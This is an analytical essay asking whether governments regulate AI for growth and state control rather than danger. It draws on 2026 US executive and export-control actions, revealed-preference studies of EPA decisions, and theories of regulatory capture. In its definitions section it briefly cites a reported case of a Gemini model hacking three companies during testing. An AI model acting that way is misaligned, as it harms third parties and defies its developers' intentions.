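# Does AI regulation follow industrial policy and state power rather than danger?

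## The claim, its three forms and the argument for it

AI regulation consists of the laws, orders, export rules and agreements through which governments shape what companies may do with artificial intelligence. Officials usually justify it by the harm that AI could cause. Many observers who otherwise agree on little think this justification is misleading. They think governments regulate AI mainly to make their own industry grow and to gain power over the companies that build AI, and that they reduce danger when it suits them.

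Two US government actions, ten days apart in June 2026, help explain why people find this claim plausible. On 2 June President Donald Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models before release. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is not to be read as authorising "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote privately to Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, telling it that it needed a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends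 Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls 18 days later, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

Strictly speaking, the letter did not breach the order, because the disclaimer covered only its own section, another clause left every agency's existing powers unchanged, and Commerce relied on a 2018 export statute. Officials also say that danger was the reason for the letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee that it was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the ..." (S&P Global, 2026). Still, anyone who had used the 2 June wording to predict what the government would do that month would have been wrong.

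### The terms

An AI lab is a company that builds frontier models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at least about as capable as the best models at the time. Mythos 5 was one in June 2026, but it will stop being one as more capable models are released.

Such models can do harm in two main ways. Misuse is harm that people do using AI, as when a criminal has a model find a flaw in a bank's software and write the code to exploit it. Misalignment is when a system acts against its developers' intentions. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* cites Google's disclosure that its Gemini model hacked three companies during testing. Risk reduction is any action that makes either kind of harm less likely or less severe.

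Safety and security overlap, and officials often use the words together, but they differ. Safety is freedom from harm of any origin, so a model that gives a patient the wrong dose is unsafe even if nobody meant ill. Security is the protection of a state and its systems from adversaries, for instance by stopping a foreign intelligence service from stealing a model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift in US policy from safety to security since 2023. A government can harden its networks against foreign hackers and do nothing about models that cause harm without any attacker. But a critic who treats every security measure as a pursuit of state power will underestimate how much policy reduces risk, since keeping a dangerous tool from hostile hackers prevents misuse.

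Industrial policy is government action meant to make a chosen domestic industry larger or more competitive. For example, under a programme that Trump created in July 2025, companies selected to sell American AI abroad get faster licence reviews and priority access to federal credit, as Axios reported in *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026).

Control is a government's power to decide who may build, sell or use a technology, whether or not that makes it safer. One form is licensing, which bars a product from release without government permission, as most countries do with new medicines. Another is export control, which legally restricts giving foreign persons or countries access to a technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that handing controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil may legally count as exporting it to that person's home country.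 A lab in California may therefore need a licence to show source code to one of its own foreign engineers.

### The argument in four premises

1. Costly actions show a government's priorities better than its statements do.
2. Governments' actions towards AI labs fit growth and control better than they fit risk reduction.
3. Safety regulation of other industries has often departed from its stated purpose, and in recurring ways.
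4. So one should expect AI regulation to do the same.

Premises 1 and 2 support a judgement about what governments have already done with AI, without relying on history. Premise 3 adds the history, and premise 4 draws a prediction from it. Someone can therefore accept the judgement about AI while rejecting every comparison with nuclear power, or find the AI record too short to judge and rest the whole case on older industries.

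Premise 1 relies on the difference between talk and action. A minister can easily give a speech about safety. It is much harder to hold back a profitable product, spend public money or offend an industry, so a government that does these things presumably wants something from them. In May 2026 Trump called off a signing ceremony for an earlier draft of the June order, although several companies had planned to send executives. PBS reported his explanation that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", meaning America's lead over China and everyone else. In this case his explanation is consistent with his decision, and both concern growth.

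Actions reveal a government's priorities only among the options it has. The main rival explanation is that governments do want less danger but lack the knowledge, legal authority or agreement to reduce it. The June order, for example, may be voluntary because the government lacked power more than concern. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026), though hostile to the order, concedes that Trump could not lawfully have imposed mandatory licensing without a statute. But Commerce did find a statute ten days after the order, on a reading of export law that Harvard Law Review calls "a considerable stretch". Legal limits are a weaker excuse for inaction when a government is willing to stretch the law, though one emergency letter is thin evidence of what courts would let it do routinely.

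The argument depends mostly on premise 2. Bharath Reddy (2026) of Takshashila, an Indian policy institute, states it most broadly in *Why AI Governance Keeps Prioritising Speed Over Safety*, which reports the institute's verdict that every major power chose innovation over safety, and that chips, data centres and home-grown models now drive policy more than safety does. Many American examples can be cited in support. In December 2025, for instance, Trump signed an order to discourage state AI laws that conflict with his lighter-touch approach (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

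Growth and control often conflict. The same administration produced both the programme to sell American AI abroad and the letter that cut foreigners off from two American models, eleven months apart. If critics attribute every loosening of the rules to the pursuit of growth and every tightening to the pursuit of control, nothing a government does could count against their claim. Premise 2 is informative only where an action has features that a concern with danger would not explain.

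Such features exist, and people can check them. After reviewing the report that it believed lay behind the June letter, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws. If Anthropic is right, withdrawing only its models did little to make anyone safer, and control looks like the better explanation. If Fable 5 could do much more than its rivals once its safeguards were bypassed, singling it out was a reasonable way to reduce risk. Whether the letter supports or undermines premise 2 therefore depends on how the bypassed model's capabilities compared with those of its rivals.

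Critics support premise 3 with examples from nuclear power, aviation, offshore drilling and chemicals, and point mainly to three patterns. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. A dual mandate legally requires one agency both to promote an industry and to police it. An enforcement gap is the difference between what a safety law requires and what inspectors check, penalise or stop.

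Examples of failed regulation may be unrepresentative, since failures make better stories. When the economist Maxwell Tabarrok (2024) offered American environmental law as a warning in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, one reader answered with the Clean Air Act and the bans on leaded petrol and on CFCs, the chemicals that thinned the ozone layer. To predict that AI regulation will fail because past regulation has often failed, a critic has to show that the failures outnumber the successes or resemble the case of AI more closely.

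Premise 4 concerns whether AI resembles them. Frontier labs are few and rich, which gives them the means to influence rules, and their products have military uses, which gives states a motive to seek control. Other features are harder to interpret. Anthropic protested against the June letter but wrote in the same statement that government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. This may be candour about danger, but an established company might also want such a process if it expected to meet the requirements more easily than its competitors.

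### Strong, middle and weak forms

People who make the claim do not all mean the same thing by it, and evidence that sinks one version can leave another untouched.

In the strong form, danger plays no part in AI regulation. A single clear case of a government making a real sacrifice of growth or control because it feared harm would refute this. The cases that defenders of government usually offer are suggestive but involve little sacrifice. In the discussion under Tabarrok's essay, one commenter asked why Biden's Commerce Secretary would want Paul Christiano, a researcher known for his work on misalignment, in a top post at the US AI Safety Institute if officials cared only about other things. An employee of the British institute added that colleagues there were considering both misuse and misalignment. Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to found an AI Security Institute,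 which LawAI (2026) interprets as a move to understand what frontier models can do and what they mean for security. A determined sceptic can dismiss these cases, because premise 1 discounts actions that require little sacrifice, but the sceptic still has to explain why a government indifferent to danger would hire people to study it.

The middle form is that governments act on danger mainly when doing so also serves growth or control. The existence of safety institutes, however many, doesn't refute it. Refuting it would require a series of cases, preferably in several countries, in which officials acted on a danger even though this slowed their own companies and gave ministers no new power. An example would be a government that delayed its leading lab's next model over misalignment, let foreign rivals catch up, and left the decision to an independent body whose rulings the lab could appeal.

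The June order fits the middle form fairly well. Trump directed the National Security Agency, which handles electronic espionage and the defence of government networks, to decide which models the scheme covers based on their "advanced cyber capabilities". These are the capabilities a state most wants to have and most fears others having. Misalignment is not part of the test. The rival explanation can account for this choice too. Agencies may have started with cyber capabilities because they know how to measure them.

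The weak form of the claim is that danger matters less to governments than they say it does. This is modest, and similar claims are probably true of most policies in most fields. A government could refute it by matching its budgets, staff and enforcement to its speeches, and by stopping risky releases regardless of the developer. The weak form is a stronger criticism of governments that publicly put safety first. Trump opened the June order by refusing to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", so by his own account growth never came second, and the gap between his words and his actions is small.

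### Who makes the argument

Libertarian economists such as Tabarrok think politicians gain from military strength and from doing favours for organised groups, but gain very little from preventing distant or global harm.

On the left, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of concentrated power in the technology industry, argues that governments pair support for national AI industries with weak regulation. Chen (2026) objects to the word "deregulation" in *The Big AI State*, a brief for the research institute Data & Society, because he thinks Trump is using extraordinary state power on the industry's behalf.

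Administrative lawyers focus on procedure. The Just Security essay describes the June order as a way for the White House and a few large companies to decide between themselves who gets access to new technology, largely outside normal rulemaking and the courts.

Some people who worry that AI could cause human extinction share this suspicion. In the comments on Tabarrok's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo thought regulatory capture was a serious danger but still wanted targeted regulation. He had left OpenAI partly because he was disillusioned with the rules then under discussion. The researcher Richard Ngo replied that he feared governments might be worse than companies at keeping AI aligned.

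These groups want opposite things. Tabarrok would keep government out. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that states are dismantling safety oversight in the hope of dominance, and concludes that they need stronger rules. The claim is about what motivates governments, so someone who accepts any form of it still has to decide whether the remedy is less regulation or better regulation.

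### Government actions from 2023 to 2026

Most of the actions below are American, because most of the leading labs are. The main European law is the European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024.

| Date | Action | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs an executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Congressional Research Service |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump rescinds Biden's order | Congressional Research Service |
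| 13 May 2025 | Commerce announces the end of a Biden-era rule on exports of AI chips and models | Harvard Law Review |
| July 2025 | Trump creates a programme to promote exports of American AI | Axios |
| 11 December 2025 | Trump signs an order to discourage state AI laws | Morrison Foerster |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs the order on voluntary government access to frontier models | Federal Register |
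| 8 June 2026 | Germany decides to set up an AI Security Institute | LawAI |
| 12 June 2026 | Commerce imposes export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Mayer Brown |
| 30 June 2026 | Commerce withdraws those controls | Spencer Fane |

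## How to infer a government's priorities from its actions

The argument's first premise is that actions that require sacrifice show a government's priorities better than its statements do. Economists make the same kind of inference about individuals. If a commuter pays a $10 toll to save twenty minutes, they must value their time at $30 an hour or more. A preference inferred from a choice among available options, rather than from a statement, is called a revealed preference.

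This inference requires three conditions. The economist has to know which options the commuter had, since paying a toll on the only bridge out of town proves very little. The commuter has to know the consequences of each option, here how long each road takes. And the choices have to come from one chooser with stable aims. If two people share the car and only one of them hates traffic, the tolls they pay may not reflect what either of them wants.

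### How governments fall short of these conditions

An agency can do only what the law allows, and outsiders easily mistake a legal limit for indifference. In a 1980 case about the industrial chemical benzene, the US Supreme Court ruled that the workplace safety agency OSHA must show that a risk is "significant" before regulating it. When OSHA leaves a chemical unregulated, its officials may be unconcerned, or they may lack the evidence to meet that standard.

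The law can also make officials look more zealous than they are. The economist Kip Viscusi (2006) compared 76 American safety rules by their cost per life saved. No rule from the federal aviation or road safety agencies cost more than $4.4 million per life, while one Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule on waste disposal sites cost $100 billion. If these figures reflected officials' own preferences, EPA officials would value a life over 20,000 times as highly as aviation officials do. Viscusi attributes the spread largely to statutes. The statutes behind the EPA's rules often require it to promote health and safety without requiring it to consider cost, and some forbid it from considering cost at all.

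But government itself sets the legal limits on its agencies. In 1986 Congress directed the EPA to seek permanent remedies in Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up hazardous waste sites. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Superfund Waste*, legislators wanted to stop the Reagan administration's alleged favouritism towards polluters. An expensive permanent clean-up may therefore reflect the priorities of Congress in 1986 more than those of the EPA officials who ordered it. Similarly, when a legislature refuses an agency's request for power, the lack of legal authority is a good excuse for the agency's inaction but a poor one for the legislature's.

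If nobody has measured a hazard, officials' inaction does not show that they tolerate it. Cropper, Evans and colleagues (1992), in *The Determinants of Pesticide Regulation*, collected 245 EPA decisions on pesticides that cause cancer in laboratory animals. The agency had an estimate of the cancer risk to workers who applied the pesticide in only 129 of those decisions, and to workers who mixed it in only 77.

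Officials can also misjudge a risk even when they have data on it. Viscusi and Gayer (2015), in *Behavioral Public Choice*, argue that regulators share the biases of ordinary people and answer to a public that has them too, so policy often reflects those errors. Some errors come from the way agencies calculate. To estimate exposure to a chemical, EPA analysts multiply its concentration by how much people take in and for how long, and they choose a high value for each. If each value has only a 5% chance of being exceeded and the three are independent, the chance that all of them are really that high is 1 in 8,000. An official who approves a costly rule based on such an estimate may value lives very highly, or may believe that the danger is much greater than it is.

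A government is also made up of many people, who come and go. Five administrators headed the EPA between 1975 and 1989. The Department of Agriculture regulated pesticides until 1970, when the EPA took over, partly because critics thought the department paid too little attention to environmental and consumer groups, according to Resources for the Future's *An Analysis of EPA Pesticide Regulation*. Agriculture officials still reviewed the bans that the EPA was considering, and a decision that passes between two agencies may not match the priorities of either.

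Disagreement can even produce choices that no single set of aims would explain. Suppose three ministries decide by majority vote what to do about a hazardous solvent. The health ministry prefers a ban, then a warning label, then doing nothing. The trade ministry prefers a label, then doing nothing, then a ban. The finance ministry prefers doing nothing, then a ban, then a label, because it thinks labels cost money and change little. A majority then prefers a ban to a label, a label to doing nothing, and doing nothing to a ban. Theorists call this a Condorcet cycle. An observer who saw all three votes might conclude that the government was confused or lying, even though each ministry's preferences were consistent.

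Officials also have interests of their own. The Food and Drug Administration can approve a dangerous drug or keep a good one from patients, and both mistakes damage people's health. Viscusi observes that the agency gets more blame for approving a dangerous drug, and so gives that mistake more weight. An outsider would have trouble telling whether the agency's caution came from fear of blame or concern for safety.

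### Highways, pesticides and hazardous waste

Economists have inferred the priorities of government agencies from the decisions those agencies made. In 1965, a graduate student at Berkeley asked Daniel McFadden for help with data on where California's highway department had put its freeways, according to Econlib's *Daniel L. McFadden*. At the time, economists lacked good tools for studying choices between separate options, such as freeway routes, rather than choices of how much to buy.

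McFadden (1976), in *The Revealed Preferences of a Government Bureaucracy*, inferred the department's decision rule from the routes it chose. In a study of this kind, the analyst lists the options at each decision and their features, such as cost, traffic and local politics, then looks for the weights that make the actual choices most probable. McFadden used this method to test what kind of cost-benefit calculation the department applied, how it valued indirect costs and benefits, and whether politics influenced its routes.

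McFadden claimed only that an organisation behaves "as if" it follows the rule he infers, which can be true even if nobody in the highway department ever had the weights in mind. The method can therefore show what a department gave up and what it got in return, but not what anyone there was thinking.

Cropper and colleagues applied similar reasoning to pesticides. Their 245 decisions covered 19 active ingredients, each considered separately for every food crop on which farmers used it, and the EPA completed the reviews between 1975 and 1989. It banned 96 of the uses, or 39%. The researchers modelled the probability of a ban as

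P(ban) = P(a₁R + a₂B + a₃X + u ≥ 0)

where R stands for the risks of a use, B for its economic benefits, X for whether interest groups had commented, and u for everything they could not measure. If the EPA was following the pesticide statute, which told it to balance risks against benefits, a₁ should be positive and a₂ negative.

The EPA's pesticide decisions reflected both cancer risk and benefits to growers, at least when the risk was to the workers who faced the greatest danger. Where the EPA had estimates, the average lifetime cancer risk to people applying the pesticide was about 1.2% for the uses it banned and 0.015% for those it allowed. An extra $1 million in benefits to growers lowered the probability of a ban by about one percentage point. The data gave no reason to prefer a rival theory, that regulators always act above one level of risk and never act below another, whatever the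 cost, over simple balancing of risks and benefits.

The weights also imply a value of about $35 million for each cancer case avoided among applicators. The estimated weight on applicators' risk was 0.00067 for each extra lifetime cancer case per million workers. Cropper and colleagues assumed 35-year careers and 10,000 exposed workers, which converts this to a weight of about 2.35 per case avoided. Each million dollars of benefit to growers had a weight of 0.066 in the other direction, and dividing 2.35 by 0.066 gives about $35 million.

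That figure is uncertain. Its standard error is $19.5 million, and it depends on the assumed number of workers. The same researchers say that a few dozen to a few thousand people might apply a pesticide to a given crop, and assuming 1,000 workers gives $355 million. For consumers who ate pesticide residues on food, the implied price was only $60,000 per case. Officials may have cared more about a small, identifiable group of workers at high risk, or they may have discounted the estimates for food, which experts knew to be too high. The decisions alone therefore do not show whether the $60,000 reflects what officials valued or what they believed.

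Interest groups also mattered. Environmental groups had commented on 73% of the uses that the EPA banned and 33% of those it allowed, while growers' organisations had commented on 4% and 14%. With risks and benefits held constant, a comment from environmentalists had about twice the effect of one from growers, but growers and academics, who seem mostly to have taken the growers' side, together outweighed the environmentalists. Some of the EPA's final decisions were more lenient than its proposals, and others were stricter. It dropped all seven bans it had proposed for lindane, but extended a single proposed ban on DBCP to all twelve food uses.

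Political pressure and concern for safety are hard to separate, even when a study estimates the effects of comments and risks separately. Environmental groups commented more often on pesticides that endangered marine life, and growers commented more often when they had more to lose. The law required the EPA to consider both the danger and the losses, so some of the apparent influence of lobbying may be the influence of these facts. On the other hand, the researchers could not measure the influence of pesticide manufacturers, who commented on nearly every decision, because comparing decisions cannot reveal an influence that is present in nearly all of them. This is a serious limitation for anyone looking for regulatory capture.

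The model may also understate the EPA's concern for safety, because it treats any decision short of a ban as permission to continue. But the agency imposed restrictions in 52% of cases, often requiring protective clothing. *An analysis of regulatory decisions on food-use pesticides*, a later study that Cropper supervised, covers 2,722 uses and finds that dietary health risks influenced measures to reduce people's exposure.

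The evidence on hazardous waste reflects less well on regulators. In *Are Risk Regulators Rational?*, Viscusi and Hamilton (1999) studied Superfund decisions at 130 sites and found that political variables and biases in risk perception largely explained how much risk the EPA aimed to leave after clean-up. Officials anchored on particular figures, overweighted dangers that came easily to mind, and did not distinguish between risks to actual residents and risks to possible future residents. Politics also affected how much the agency spent per cancer case averted, especially in the least efficient clean-ups. In *How costly is “clean”?*, a companion paper on 150 sites, Hamilton and Viscusi (1999) calculated that most clean-ups would each prevent less than a tenth of one cancer case, at over $100 million per case.

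Whether this is irrational depends partly on how one measures risk. A reviewer for the Independent Institute imagines two sites that would each cost $200 million to clean up. At one, a thousand people each face a 1 in 1,000 risk of cancer; at the other, forty thousand people each face a 1 in 10,000 risk. The smaller site should produce one cancer and the larger site four, so cleaning up the larger site first would prevent more cancer. But the reviewer says that Superfund law requires the EPA to go by the risk to each individual, which puts the smaller site first. An observer who assumed that officials were trying to minimise cancer cases would wrongly suspect them of some other motive.

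In *The Superfund Debate* (2000), a review of the pair's book, Katherine Probst objects more broadly that choosing between these measures is a value judgement, and that no objective measure of risk exists to settle it. She also defends giving some attention to hypothetical residents. Superfund arose largely from Love Canal, where people had built houses on an old industrial site. Her point weakens the charge of irrationality more than the finding about politics. A different view of risk might justify protecting future residents, but it would not explain why political variables helped determine the targets.

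Gupta, Van Houtven and Cropper examined how the EPA chose between permanent and cheaper cleanups at over 100 Superfund sites. The EPA preferred incinerating contaminated soil to containing it, and at larger sites it appeared willing to pay up to $40 million more for incineration. They found little evidence that a community's social and economic make-up affected this trade-off.

So regulators in these programmes responded to danger, or at least perceived danger, and to pressure. Lobbying behind a decision doesn't prove that officials were indifferent to the risk, and officials who cite a real risk may still have acted because of pressure.

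### Five tests for a short record

If an agency has made hundreds of similar decisions, statisticians can estimate how much weight it gave each consideration. No government has made nearly that many decisions about AI labs, so observers have to examine them case by case. They can ask five questions: what triggered an action, whom it affected and whom it spared, which instrument officials used, what ended it, and where money and staff went.

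| Test | Prediction if safety leads | Prediction if growth leads | Prediction if control leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | New evidence of harm or of a dangerous capability | Industry complaints, or a foreign rival catching up | A company's refusal to cooperate, or a technology slipping out of the state's reach |
| Who is hit and spared | Equally dangerous products get equal treatment | Foreign firms bear the cost and domestic firms escape it | Independent firms bear the cost and compliant firms escape it |
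| Instrument | Testing, safety standards, and bans with published criteria | Subsidies, faster permits, fewer rules | Permissions that officials can grant or revoke at will, or privileged access for the state |
| Ending | The maker fixes the danger, or new evidence shows that it was small | The cost to industry becomes too high | The company gives officials what they wanted |
| Money and staff | Inspectors, testing laboratories, research on hazards | Infrastructure, cheap credit, export promotion | Intelligence work, and staff who supervise particular companies |

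Each test can mislead. The trigger is probably the least reliable, because officials can wait for a convenient accident before doing something they already wanted to do. Selective treatment is more informative, but the observer must first check for innocent reasons. A product that escapes a ban may be more useful than its rivals, harder to replace, or outside the agency's legal powers. In 1989 the EPA banned the fungicide captan on 44 crops, having estimated that its benefits were negligible on all of them, and left it legal on 21 others. Someone who didn't know about that estimate might suspect political favoritism toward the growers of the 21 crops.

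The same policy instrument can also serve both safety and state power. Governments license medicines for safety, but licences also give them power over drug companies. The details of a licensing scheme help to distinguish the two motives. A government that mainly wanted control would tend to avoid published criteria and a right of appeal, because they make a licence less useful for extracting favours.

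How an action ended is often better evidence of a government's priorities than how the action began, because officials have had time to learn the facts by the end. Safety is the natural explanation if they lift a ban after the maker repairs the defect, but not if the defect remains and the maker has agreed to something unrelated. But a court may have forced the government to end an action it wanted to continue.

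Budgets are harder to fake than announcements, but raw totals can mislead. A power station costs far more than the people who inspect it, so a government that spends twenty times as much on building as on inspection does not necessarily value growth twenty times as highly as safety. A better test is whether the inspectors have enough money and staff to do the job the law gives them.

### Combining the evidence

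No test is conclusive, but an observer can combine the results of several using Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. To compare safety with control, the observer takes the existing odds that safety rather than control is the leading motive and multiplies them by the probability of the action if safety leads, divided by its probability if control leads. These two probabilities, which statisticians call likelihoods, need not add up to one, because each assumes a different motive.

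An observer wants to know whether a hypothetical agency that regulates household heaters puts safety or control first, and starts with odds of 1:1. The agency then bans a dangerous heater. The observer judges that the agency would do this with probability 0.6 if it put safety first and 0.3 if it put control first. The first probability is twice the second, so the odds become 2:1 in favour of safety.

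The agency then lets a firm that the government favours keep selling an equally dangerous heater. The observer puts the probability of that decision at 0.3 if the agency's main priority is safety and 0.6 if it is control. The ratio of these probabilities is one half, so the odds return to 1:1. The ban still protected people from the first heater, but the two decisions together give the observer no reason to favour either explanation.

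The numbers are the observer's judgements, and a critic may dispute them. The example also leaves out growth, mixed motives and mistakes, each of which would need its own likelihoods.

Multiplying the ratios also assumes that, given either motive, the two decisions are independent. If safety leads, for example, banning the first heater must not change the 0.3 probability that the agency spares the second. That probability might rise to 0.5 if the agency had only one laboratory and was using it to test the first heater. The final odds would then be 2 × 0.5/0.6, or 5:3 in favour of safety.

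Counting related decisions separately can also make the evidence look much stronger than it is. The EPA's 44 captan bans came from one review of one chemical. An observer who treated them as independent, and doubled the odds that safety was the priority with each ban, would go from even odds to about 18 trillion to one.

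## Why safety rules can come to serve the regulated industry

The EPA's pesticide decisions responded to lobbying as well as to danger. The best-known economic account of which lobbies win such contests, and what they ask for, is George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Stigler, of the University of Chicago, argued that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and that it mainly benefits them. He wrote mostly about prices and who may enter a trade, so applying his theory to safety takes extra steps.

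### What an industry wants from the state

Unlike a company, the state can force people to pay or obey. Stigler thought an industry could profit from this power in four ways. It can ask for subsidies, such as the $1.5 billion that American airlines collected for carrying air mail up to 1968. It can ask officials to keep out new rivals. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed airlines, had not let any new trunk carrier start since its creation in 1938. An industry can also ask the state to discourage substitutes and support complements. Butter producers, for example, want less margarine and more bread. Finally, it can ask the state to fix prices that the firms could not maintain on their own.

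Stigler expected any industry with enough political power to try to control entry, because government subsidies attract newcomers, who then share the money. AI labs might want cheap credit for data centres, a licence that newcomers struggle to get, or restrictions on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They seem less likely to seek a legal minimum price for chatbots.

Voters let this happen because each of them loses little. By Stigler's figures, quotas on imported oil cost Americans at least $5 billion a year, or about $25 per person. Hardly anyone would study oil policy to save $25, but a refiner with millions at stake would hire lobbyists and help unseat a politician who voted against its interests. Economists call this concentrated gains and dispersed costs.

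Stigler's best evidence came from weight limits on lorries, which every American state had by the early 1930s, supposedly to protect the roads. He found that the limits were looser where roads were good, but also where farmers owned many lorries and where lorries competed less with railways because most rail freight travelled long distances. Together these three factors explained about half the variation between states for four-wheel lorries and a quarter for six-wheel ones. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds for lorries serving one railway station, but 7,000 pounds for those serving two or more. A lorry does the same damage to a road however many stations it serves, so only protection of the railways explains the difference.

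His evidence on licensed occupations, such as barbers and vets, was weaker, and he admitted that those results were not robust. The largest firms also did not always benefit most. Under the original oil quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%, because politicians consider the number of firms as well as how much oil they process.

Later scholars accepted Stigler's insight but narrowed his claim. A ProMarket essay published fifty years after the article lists five core weaknesses, starting with overclaiming. In *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, Carrigan and Coglianese point out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, although readers now associate the article with it. Richard Epstein, in the subtitle of his chapter in *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022), by Lancieri, Zingales and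 colleagues, accepts interest-group politics but adds that "Industry Often Comes Second".

### A regulator between voters and industry

Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, explained in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) that an industry rarely gets everything it wants because regulators need support from voters as well as the industry. Peltzman wrote about prices, but the same reasoning applies to safety standards.

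Let s be the strictness of the standard and π the industry's profit, which falls as s rises. The regulator chooses s to maximise political support, M(s, π). Voters like more safety up to a point, and the industry rewards officials for higher profits. At the best choice for the regulator, a slightly stricter standard neither raises nor lowers total support:

∂M/∂s + (∂M/∂π) × π′(s) = 0

The first term is the support the regulator gains from voters by tightening the standard a little. The second is the support it loses from the industry, and it is negative because π′(s), the change in profit, is negative.

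At the public's ideal standard, voters want no more safety, so the first term is zero and only the industry's loss remains. The regulator then gains by loosening the rule. With no standard at all, the industry's ideal here, voters usually care enough about the first bit of safety that the regulator gains by tightening. The regulator therefore chooses a standard between the two.

For example, suppose that a standard of strictness s wins the regulator 12s − s² units of support from voters, which peaks at s = 6. Each extra unit of strictness costs the industry 4 units of profit, and each unit of profit is worth w units of support to the regulator. To maximize total support, the regulator sets 12 − 2s equal to 4w, so s = 6 − 2w. The standard is 4 if w is 1 and 2 if w is 2, and the regulator sets no standard if w is 3 or more.

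In this model, danger influences the official through voters, even if the official doesn't personally care about it. A rule weaker than the public wants is therefore poor evidence for the strong form of the claim about AI, that danger plays no part in regulation. The model fits the weak form better.

The calculation changes if stricter rules make some firms richer. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports Peltzman's later point that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still reduce competition. Large drug companies can afford the trials that the Food and Drug Administration requires far more easily than small ones. The Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 imposed costly rules on banks, and many smaller banks left the market.

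A rule that cost every AI developer $10 million a year would take 0.1% of the revenue of a lab earning $10 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up earning $20 million. If start-ups gave up, the large lab's profit might rise as the standard became stricter. A regulator who needed that lab's support would then make the standard stricter than the public's ideal. So capture can produce rules that are too strict as well as too lax, and nobody can identify it from strictness alone.

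### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle described in 1983 how a self-interested group and a sincere one can support the same rule. Baptists in the American South wanted the law to close liquor shops on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, gained because the law shut their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists supplied a respectable argument for the law, and the two groups didn't need to coordinate.

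The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, casts people who worry about AI risk as the Baptists and established labs as the bootleggers. In its account, the labs may prefer regulation to competition because competition is fierce. It says that five or six companies have taken turns in the lead, about ten more are close behind, and prices adjusted for quality have fallen by roughly 80% since 2023.

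A motive is not evidence that labs obtained any particular rule, though, and some safety bills spare small firms. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have imposed documentation and review duties only on the largest AI companies, and only for a narrow class of advanced models. Such an exemption may not last. Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that models improve so fast that a fixed threshold for frontier models eventually covers smaller firms, which may be unable to comply.

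R Street would rather leave more of the work to private bodies, such as insurers and credit-rating agencies. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, use rating agencies as a warning, because banks paid the agencies that rated their bonds, which gave the agencies an incentive to rate them generously. Ball proposes a middle course. The government would authorise competing private certifiers, and labs that sign up would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. Ball's safeguards against a race to the bottom would need to be strong, because a lab choosing its certifier has much the same incentive to pick a lenient one as a bank choosing its rating agency.

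### Information and shared outlook

An industry can also influence officials without offering them anything, because they may depend on it for facts. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that Anthropic, where he is chief science officer, had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, uses 10²⁶ operations as its threshold. An official relying on outside estimates could easily have misjudged which models the law covered.

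In *Regulating AI*, Callander (2025) cites his work with H. Li showing that firms have little reason to reveal what they know about harm while they hope to profit, and that more competition makes the problem worse. He sees regulation as a race between officials, who mostly learn about a technology's harms by watching people use it, and the industry, which gains money and political power as that use grows. By the time officials know what rule they want, they may be too weak to pass it. Callander points to cryptocurrency firms, which became the largest political contributors in the 2024 American elections.

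Firms that enter a market early also get involved in politics early. Callander expects them to lobby for technical standards that suit their own methods, which would push later firms to copy those methods instead of trying something better. He suggests creating a dedicated AI agency before the industry becomes too strong, but concedes that the industry might capture the agency too.

Officials may also come to see the world as the industry does, which the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture. He argues that financial regulators favour people they admire, meet socially or regard as being on their side. This is more likely in AI because there are few experts, and a government that wants someone who has trained a frontier model must usually hire from a lab. The AI Now Institute complains that the American and British safety institutes developed many of their testing standards with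 companies such as Anthropic and Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. But a government that refused to consult anyone who had trained a frontier model might write worse tests.

### Lobbying and election money

Kevin Wei and colleagues asked 17 AI policy experts how companies influence American policy, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts worried mostly that capture would lead to no regulation, to weak regulation, or to rules that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others. They mentioned these channels most often:

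| Channel | What companies do | Interviews that mentioned it, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Influence which problems officials take up | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby and argue for particular policies | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influence researchers, for example through funding | 10 |
| Information management | Control what officials learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Benefit from officials' admiration | 7 |
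| Media capture | Influence press coverage | 7 |

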